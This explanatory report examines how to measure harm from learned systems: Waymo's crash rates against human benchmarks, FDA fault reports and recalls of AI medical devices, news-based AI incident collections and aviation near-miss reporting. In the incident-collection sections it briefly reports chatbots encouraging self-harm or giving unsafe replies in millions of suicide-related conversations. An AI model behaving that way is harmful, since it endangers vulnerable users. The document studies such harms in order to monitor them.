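The crash count comes from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to file since 2021 under a standing order on crashes involving automated cars. At first the order covered almost any contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In June 2025 the regulator set a threshold of $1,000 in damage for crashes without injuries, but kept the stricter rule for single-vehicle crashes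 and for those in which the automated car struck something. No data on human drivers follow the same rule, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing minor crashes and now compares crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

Waymo itself reports the mileage used to calculate its crash rate, counting "rider-only" miles, which its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Crash counts alone can mislead when a fleet is growing. In Los Angeles, Waymo's crashes tripled while its crash rate per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

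The human benchmark combines police crash records with state estimates of miles driven. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates, and they count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash per 200 miles. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

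Waymo then corrects the human crash rate for unreported crashes. The police never hear about an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. The estimate is national and may be wrong for particular cities. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

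The last correction is for location. Suppose that human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.4. If a robotaxi fleet does 80 percent of its driving in the centre, the right benchmark is 5.2, the rate human drivers would have with that mix of driving. A fleet rate of 3 crashes per million miles is 25 percent above the human average but 42 percent below the adjusted benchmark.

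### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo drove its 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages Waymo published and the number of crashes it says it avoided.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
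|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |

These figures include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent.

The largest of these reductions, for serious crashes, is based on only three crashes, the smallest count. That count is consistent with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 85 to 99 percent. Results for single cities are even less certain. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have a 15 percent chance of having none.

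The count of three may also be incomplete. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if a police report says so, and marks it "unknown" if it can't obtain the report in time. Its figures imply three serious crashes to December 2025, when 38 were expected, and still three to March 2026, when 50 were expected, so the total did not rise over the most recent 100 million miles. But in June 2026 an SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and Waymo told the regulator that the SUV's driver had serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The June total apparently leaves this crash out, either because the police graded the injuries as less serious or because their report had not arrived. If Waymo has missed three such crashes, the reduction is 90 percent rather than 95.

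### Which crashes fell least

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
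| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected of human drivers. In most of Waymo's front-to-rear crashes, another driver runs into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48, a vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a red light, where even a perfect driver could have done little to avoid the crash.

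A car that brakes for no good reason could also be hit from behind. Understanding AI found a couple of possible cases, including one in which the car stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. If such braking were common, Waymo's cars should be hit from behind more often than other cars. Teoh and colleagues found that in two-vehicle crashes, they were hit from behind 40 percent less often than cars driven by humans, although chance could explain the difference. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

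Most of what researchers know about who hit whom comes from the operators' own descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from the descriptions that all the automated-car companies filed. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. People who read the same descriptions may be misled in the same way. Even when Jang relied on the points of contact, though, automated cars in the more severe rear-end crashes were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle.

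### The insurers' study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for IIHS, which US car insurers fund. To avoid guessing how many crashes human drivers leave unreported, they tried to count only the automated cars' crashes that a person would have reported. They began with 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and discarded about a quarter, mostly because the car was not on a public road, a human was driving or no real crash had occurred. For each of the other 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

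Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent (interval 60 to 75 percent). Los Angeles counts for more in the human average than in Waymo's mileage, but reweighting the average by Waymo's miles in each city changes the reduction by only one percentage point.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | All crashes | Injury crashes |
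|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −81% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −77% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | none occurred |

The Austin result is based on two crashes, so it is compatible with a rate anywhere from 87 percent below the human rate to almost four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and, by its own count, had 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

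Chance accounts for some of the gap between the 35 percent reduction in San Francisco and Waymo's figures, because a sample of 25 crashes is compatible with any reduction from 4 to 58 percent. But the crash rate used for human drivers there is also oddly low. Drivers around San Francisco and Phoenix have almost the same rate of injury crashes, 1.27 and 1.33 per million miles, yet the police record about half as many crashes of all kinds in San Francisco. Waymo says California's police records systematically leave out crashes that only damage property. Arizona also requires a report at $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California. Both differences would make San Francisco's drivers look safer than they are in the comparison of all crashes, but would affect the comparison of injuries much less. IIHS found a 76 percent reduction in injuries.

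The two studies also compare Waymo with different drivers. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo's cars mostly drove in the city itself. Waymo's location-weighted benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is now 6.71 per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from the weighting, so the size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on a statistical model of where crashes happen. Waymo's present rate there, 0.67, is below both benchmarks, and is 47 percent below the IIHS figure, which leaves out unreported injuries.

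### Disputes about the benchmark

Waymo's employees chose the benchmark, supply the mileage and write the crash descriptions. But anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, and Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, had already reported similar results at 56.7 million miles, with no crash type significantly worse than for human drivers. IIHS built its own benchmark but had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures. If there were no real reduction, Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold to show one of 82 percent.

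Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A later study covered 25.3 million miles, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives that study's reductions as 88 percent for property damage and 92 percent for injury. Liability claims mostly concern crashes for which the insured driver may be responsible. Waymo's cars are often hit by others, so one would expect claims to fall further than crashes. Waymo staff helped write both studies, which makes them less independent than the IIHS study.

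The newness of Waymo's cars seems to explain little of its advantage in the claims data. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that human drivers in newer cars had only about 14 percent fewer property claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Waymo's cars may also be better maintained than other newer cars, but maintenance would have to matter far more than a car's age to explain much of the advantage.

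The benchmark also includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. IIHS accepts that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe", and that comparing it with a competent, attentive driver is a legitimate alternative. That comparison is hard to make because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. As a rough test, suppose that impaired and reckless drivers account for half of all crashes and a negligible share of the miles. Removing them would halve the benchmark, and Waymo would then have 64 percent fewer injury crashes instead of 82, and 90 percent fewer serious ones instead of 95. This comparison matters most to passengers who would otherwise have ridden with a sober taxi driver.

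Waymo compares better with human drivers after correcting for the time of day. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used traffic data to estimate human crash rates by hour, and found that they peak between midnight and 4 a.m. Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles late at night and in dense areas than human drivers do. Human drivers who drove at the same times and places would have between 1.4 and 1.7 times as many crashes as the average driver. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles.

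These comparisons exclude freeways, which account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS cities. Waymo began selling freeway trips in California in November 2025, but it has too few freeway miles for a comparison and has now suspended the service nationwide. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's regulator had called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" after cars entered a construction closure. Nobody was hurt, so the problem would not have shown up in injury counts.

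Waymo's count also leaves out crashes that its vehicles cause without making contact, because the police records used for comparison list only vehicles that make contact. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it may favour software whose typical mistake is to stop in the wrong place. In October 2025, for example, two vehicles collided while one was steering around a Waymo that had stopped on a freeway, and the Waymo would not count as a crashed vehicle.

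Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty, and 81 percent of the crashes involving empty Waymos damaged only property, compared with 55 percent of those involving occupied ones. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, inside or outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Airbag crashes fell by 82 percent, the same as injury crashes, so empty cars can't be the main reason injury crashes fell.

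Empty driving also raises the number of crashes per mile with a passenger. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury-crash rate per million miles with a passenger would be about 1.3, twice its rate over all miles. That is still well below the human benchmark of 3.77, and human taxis also drive empty between fares. IIHS warns that added traffic from robotaxis could reduce or even reverse their benefit to the public.

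### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes. The regulator's data for 2021 to 2024 show no fatal crashes involving an automated car, but this is weak evidence. In the IIHS cities, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, counting each driver separately. At that rate, Waymo would have had about one fatal crash in its 50 million miles, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of avoiding any.

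Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would on average be in about six fatal crashes. This is twice the number of deaths that the national rate implies, partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts once for each car. Waymo had three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, so it had at most three fatal crashes, unless police reports are missing. If all three were fatal, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15 percent chance of doing at least as well. If only one was, the chance would be 2 percent. Waymo's cars are therefore probably in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for injuries.

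Some people have died in crashes involving a Waymo. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of one that was turning into a parking lot, and the collision threw the rider into the path of another car. In August 2026 in Dallas, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Neither account attributes the crash to Waymo's software. A fair comparison with human drivers still has to include such deaths, because the human benchmark includes every vehicle in a fatal crash, regardless of fault.

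### Other driverless fleets

US driverless-car companies must report their crashes but not their miles, which makes their crash rates hard to work out. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes for Amazon-owned Zoox between 2021 and 2024, some with a safety driver on board. Zoox's crash rate would match the human rate if it had driven 2.5 million miles in that period, and would be a quarter of the human rate if it had driven 10 million. Understanding AI lists five more Zoox crashes, all with injuries, between August 2025 and March 2026, which are just as hard to interpret without mileage.

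In July 2026 Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with no "notable" incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The federal order has no "notable" category. Even if Tesla meant that nobody was injured, human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate would average 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and have a 24 percent chance of none. By the rule of three, an injury-free record of that length would still be consistent with a rate twice the human one. Outsiders also struggle to check what happened in Tesla's crashes, because the company redacts the descriptions in its federal reports.

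Apollo Go, the largest Chinese operator to publish a figure, announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. That would be enough to measure their rate of injury crashes precisely, but the Chinese government releases no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove posts about robotaxi crashes. A few incidents have become known abroad, including one in April 2026 when Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan.

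To work around the missing mileage, Jang compared the mix of crash types. From 2021 to 2024, the share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was between a fifth and just over half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path also made up a much smaller share for driverless cars. The method can include every company, but it can't show whether any of them is safe, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix. Waymo had 79 percent of the driverless crashes, so the result is weak evidence about the smaller fleets.

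Treating a tow as a sign of a severe crash makes driverless cars look worse than they are. In Jang's data, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. The automated cars were usually hit by the other vehicle, often while standing still, so damage is unlikely to explain the difference. Operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even after a light knock.

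### Supervised driver assistance

A person is still in charge during most automated driving on public roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems on the industry's scale, so the driver must watch the road throughout. The crash rate of a Level 2 system therefore reflects both the software and the driver. Waymo's cars are Level 4 and need no driver within their permitted conditions.

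Tesla promotes its system as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical commentary, disputes this. It counts 950 crashes in federal reports for January to September 2026 in which a Tesla was using driver assistance and an airbag deployed. Of these, 414 happened off the highway. Crashes both on and off the highway had more than doubled in a year. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles driven, but part of any rise in the crash rate could come from a change in where people use the system. City and other non-highway driving rose from 36 to 42 percent of the miles in Tesla's reports.

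The mix of roads can also make the software look safer when it has no effect. Suppose drivers have three airbag crashes per million miles in cities and one on highways, with or without the software. If 42 percent of the assisted miles are in cities, the assisted cars average 1.84 crashes per million miles. If 65 percent of all drivers' miles are in cities, they average 2.3. The software would appear to prevent a fifth of crashes even though it made no difference. Drivers can also switch it off when the road looks difficult, so the hardest miles are counted as human driving. A fair test would need mileage by road type and place, as Waymo's has, and some way to account for when drivers choose to use the system.

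## Fault reports and incident collections: counts without an exposure

Waymo's crash counts are informative because the company also publishes its mileage. For most other learned systems, the public record of harm consists of reports, with no measure of use to divide them by. A report can be good evidence that a failure is possible, and it may explain how the failure happened. The number of reports is harder to interpret, because it is the product of three quantities:

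reports = exposure × harm per use × share of harms reported

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw counts mix how much a system is used, how often it causes harm and how much of that harm is reported. Suppose reports about a scan reader double in a year. If hospitals used it three times as much and reported twice the share of its errors, the harm per use fell by two thirds. If they used it half as much and reported the same share, the harm per use quadrupled.

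### Who must report a faulty medical device

Medical devices have the most developed reporting system of any field in which learned software is common. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reporting rules. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to which their device may have contributed, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, and doctors can file reports voluntarily. Each report classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death.

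Recalls are recorded separately. A recall is the removal or correction of a product that breaks the FDA's rules, so a recalled device may stay in the hospital and receive a software fix. The manufacturer usually starts the recall voluntarily.

### Five studies of nearly the same devices

Researchers have matched these records with the FDA's list of devices that use AI. Babic and colleagues counted fault reports, and Lin and colleagues counted both reports and recalls. Three other papers focus on recalls: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025), and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues,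 2026).

| Study | Devices | Fault reports | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 943 (857 malfunctions, 84 injuries, 2 deaths) | not counted |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 489 (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries, 1 death) | 113, of 40 devices |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | not counted | 182, of 60 devices |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | not counted | 162 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | used to help explain recalls | 43 devices |

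Babic's team found almost twice as many reports as Lin's, although its list of devices was only a fifth longer. Including or omitting a few products can make that much difference. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with a phone app, account for 594 of the 943 reports, so a list without them would give a total of 349. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices produced more than 98 percent of the reports. Their breakdown by product category shows less concentration, with 82 percent in the four largest categories, but on either figure most of the 823 devices had no reports.

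The recall studies disagree less. The share of devices recalled was 4.8 percent in Ren's study, 5.8 percent in Lin's and 6.3 percent in Lee's. Lee's list had 47 more devices than Ren's and 17 more recalled devices. More than a third of the extra devices being recalled is unlikely, so the two teams probably linked recalls to devices differently. Counts of recalls also differ from counts of recalled devices because manufacturers can recall the same product repeatedly, as with one device in Lin's study that had 27 recalls.

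According to Healthcare Dive, 43 percent of the recalls in Lee's study came within a year of the device's authorisation. That suggests testing before sale missed faults that soon became obvious in use, though many of the devices were new, and a device on sale for ten months can only have had an early recall. But new devices also make faults look rarer, because they have had less time to accumulate reports. Lin's team found fault reports for 7.1 percent of the devices cleared before 2021 and 2.0 percent of those cleared later.

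Publicly traded companies made about 53 percent of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls. Their recalled devices were also less likely to have undergone clinical validation. Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the study, considers the lack of clinical testing one of the most important causes of recalls. But large companies also tend to sell more units, and a device used in 1,000 hospitals has more chances to reveal a fault than a device used in ten hospitals.

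Ren's data support Dai's explanation only weakly. Manufacturers recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between devices, the link became much less certain. The clearest difference was between product types, with recalls for 12.1 percent of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1 percent of software sold alone.

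Many of the faults had nothing to do with a learned model. Some recalls in Lin's study were for hardware problems, such as a short battery life, a faulty locking mechanism and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Others were for software problems, such as a program that could bring up a different patient's scan for comparison. In Chen's study, manufacturers attributed 42 percent of recalls to software design and were still investigating another 23 percent. The "software design" category covers both models that misread images and ordinary code that puts a correct reading in the wrong file.

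Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for problems with 43 recalled devices. Problems of use were the most common kind, recorded for 12 devices. Software problems were recorded for 11 and wrong or unexpected output for 10. The researchers found no fault report or notice for 22 of the devices, so someone watching only these sources would have had no warning of about half the recalls.

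### Missing facts and misfiled deaths

A report with a full description can be useful even without an exposure, but many reports lack basic facts. None of the 943 reports in Babic's sample gave the location of the event, which matters especially for learned software because its accuracy can vary between hospitals. The date was missing from 32 percent of the reports, compared with 22 percent for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30 percent, compared with 13 percent.

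Sometimes the classification is wrong. Both deaths in the sample were among users of the glucose meter, but neither written account gave a reason to blame it. In another case, heart-scan software gave a negative result for a patient who later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The manufacturer reported an injury, but its investigation then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

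The number of reports is also a poor guide to danger. The glucose meter had 275 reports, some from people who had used it incorrectly, for example with expired test strips. A platform that sends heart-monitor alarms to hospital staff had two, but both were about emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people. Babic's team suggests that companies with many reports may be more diligent about filing them, in which case ranking products by reports would penalise the makers that follow the rules.

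### Why a loss of accuracy is not a malfunction

The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. A broken sensor clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether a wrong prediction does, because people expect a learned model to be wrong some of the time.

Babic and colleagues give the example of software that puts a patient's chance of a disease at 80 percent. If the patient turns out to be healthy, nothing has necessarily gone wrong, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the software gives the same 80 percent to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated. The reporting system collects single cases, and no single case can show this miscalibration.

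A gradual loss of accuracy through distribution shift is just as hard to report, because the software keeps running as its makers built it. Suppose a hospital's software reads 10,000 scans a quarter, 200 of which show a disease. If its sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent, it misses 40 cases instead of 20. Each extra miss looks like the ones it has always made, so nobody has an obvious event to report.

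Doctors may also stop paying attention to software they find useless. They have no reason to report it, and the manufacturer may never learn that they ignore it.

### The TruDi navigation system

Even a large rise in reports can prove little. One example is TruDi, a disputed device that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It had been on the market for about three years when its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards.

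At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about the position of an instrument. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients who had strokes after damage to a major artery are suing, and both allege that the TruDi system's AI contributed to their injuries. One of the lawsuits argues that the product was safer before AI was added. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. It says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

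Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. A ninefold increase in operations would explain the rise without any change in safety. A greater willingness to report might also explain it, as might several reports about the same operation, which the FDA says it sometimes receives. The learned component could also have made the device more dangerous. Acclarent said that component identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points, while most of the injury reports concern the position of the instruments. The fault could therefore lie in the learned component, the older tracking system or the surgeon's use of the display.

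Integra is right that the reports don't establish a cause, but they don't rule out the device either. Investigators would need the number of operations each year, the software version used in each, and recordings of what the surgeon saw.

The Reuters investigation also describes at least 16 reports alleging that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one, attributing some of the others to how data were displayed. Outsiders can't tell whether the right count is 16 or one without the recordings. Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list. Only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming, but someone who reported a wrong result may not have known what produced it.

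### Collections built from the news

No equivalent of MAUDE covers learned systems in general, so researchers rely on collections of news stories. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and human editors group them into incidents. The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses language models to sort news articles. It separates incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. When Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026, the database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

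The monitor's total is larger partly because it counts some events more than once. It groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a lawsuit months after an accident can create a second entry. It also includes general stories about a trend. Mengesha's team searched it for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search returned 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after the team removed duplicates and general stories.

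A single entry can also stand for many events. The same search of the AI Incident Database returned 12 matching incidents for 2025, which represented about 10,000 to 110,000 cases of harm. Two entries accounted for nearly all of those cases, one about a company's statement on its users and one about chatbot personas on several platforms. Adding up incidents therefore counts one person's death the same as a statistic about thousands of conversations.

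An event has to pass through six stages to enter either collection. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell someone else. The story must then reach the collection and be judged to fit its definition. Suppose a robotaxi crash has a 90 percent chance of passing each stage, and a wrongly refused loan has a 50 percent chance. About 53 percent of the crashes would be included, but fewer than 2 percent of the refused loans. If both harms were equally common, crashes would appear 34 times as often.

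Press attention also favours some companies and places. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that these sources overrepresent large AI companies in the English-speaking world. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that growing interest in AI leads to more reports, while individual failures become less newsworthy as the technology becomes routine. Its authors suspect that the second effect is much stronger. If so, harms could be rising even while the number of reports stays flat.

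California requires companies to report collisions involving their driverless cars, so an incident collection can be checked against those reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared them with the AI Incident Database month by month from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20. In more than half of the months, the database listed no driverless-car incidents, although companies had reported collisions to the state. The database was never meant to list every minor collision, but its monthly totals are almost useless for tracking the number of collisions.

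### Shares by sector, failure and severity

Percentages from these collections describe only the entries and how people or programs sorted them, so they are not estimates of which failures are most common.

Vehicles account for most of the fatal cases. Tuovinen searched three collections for *Death by AI* and found more than 50 incidents involving robots, well over 30 of them with automated vehicles and about 15 military. Most of the vehicles were Teslas, and it was often unclear whether the driver-assistance system had been on. Some of the military robots were remotely controlled and used no AI, and a person decided to attack in almost every military case. These counts don't show that cars are more dangerous than weapons, because a fatal crash on an American road leaves a police report and often a news story, while a mistaken strike may leave neither.

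The FDA's records at least include the number of devices in each medical field. In Ren's study, radiology accounts for 30 of the 43 recalled devices and 692 of the 903 devices overall. Its recall rate of 4.3 percent is slightly below the average, although the number of recalls alone would make it look like the riskiest field.

Types of failure are harder to count, because coders have to choose one cause for an event that had several. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. They found that misuse, weak governance and unsuitable settings appeared more often than model defects. Before discussion, the coders' agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the team calls these findings provisional.

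One of their examples is the Baltimore County pupil whom police handcuffed over a packet of crisps. They coded the incident as a failure of robustness and reliability, and noted that no person had confirmed the alert before the armed response. But reviewers had cancelled the alert. A school that relied on this entry might buy a better detector or add a reviewer, and neither would fix the failure to pass on the cancellation.

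*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies how companies, courts and regulators responded to incidents, such as by restricting a product, suing or denying responsibility. The study started with 9,705 entries from three collections, each entry represented by one news article, and could classify 6,893 of them. An article written on the day of an accident may be too early to mention a later lawsuit or repair.

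Of the FDA reports, 91 percent in Babic's study and 94 percent in Lin's describe malfunctions without a recorded injury. This is largely because the rules require manufacturers to report malfunctions that have not yet hurt anyone. News collections have the opposite bias, because journalists rarely cover a fault that did no damage. Neither source can show what share of all errors causes an injury.

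### What aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, the crew of another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. Partly in response, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976.

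Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an accidental breach of the rules, though not for crimes or accidents. These protections give people a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed.

Even this system can't produce error rates, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows what share of near misses gets reported. Airlines get rates from data recorded automatically on routine flights, which they can use to count, for example, how many approaches in every thousand were too fast. The voluntary reports help explain why those approaches were too fast.

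The FDA's malfunction category serves some of the same purpose as a near-miss report, and the AI Incident Database accepts reports of near harms. Pilots usually notice a near miss, but a radiologist who accepts a wrong all-clear may never find out. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, judged 53 percent of 36 publicly documented failures to be silent, meaning that they triggered no alarm and were discovered only later. The sample is small and excludes failures that nobody discovered. Confidential reporting like aviation's would therefore help most with failures that people can see, such as a car braking for a shadow.

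### What a usable system would record

Mengesha and colleagues propose that anyone counting incidents start with a question in a fixed form: among a given group exposed to a given system, how many suffered a given harm in a given period? A hospital might ask how many of its stroke patients last quarter had a scan that the software wrongly cleared. This question defines both what to count and what to divide it by.

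Their own example shows why the division matters. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number with an unsafe reply rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60 to 33 percent. These figures are rough because the team extended OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult conversations to every conversation and every company, which probably makes both shares too high. The team's model, which allowed for such uncertainty, gave a 59 percent chance that harm per conversation had fallen while use had grown.

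The record for a deployed system would need the number of uses, broken down by place and software version. Each report would need the place and version too, along with the input, the output, what the person in charge did and what happened afterwards. A report on TruDi could then be compared with operations that used the older software. Babic's team also wants manufacturers to tell the FDA every quarter about major changes to the training data or the conditions of use, and to check whether similar patients get similar results.

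Finding silent errors also takes random rechecks of cleared cases, like those evaluated for England's eye-screening programme. In the earlier example, the software's misses rose from 20 to 40 a quarter. If a radiologist rechecked a random tenth of the scans it had cleared, she would find about two misses a quarter before the change and four after it. Even with no change, she would find four or more in about one quarter in seven, so she couldn't be confident that anything had changed. If ten hospitals with the same problem combined their results, they would find about 40 misses where they expected 20, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 quarters. Pooling works well when a faulty update affects every hospital. If the cause is one hospital's new scanner, results from the other nine would make the increase harder to detect, so the record must also keep each hospital's results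 separate.

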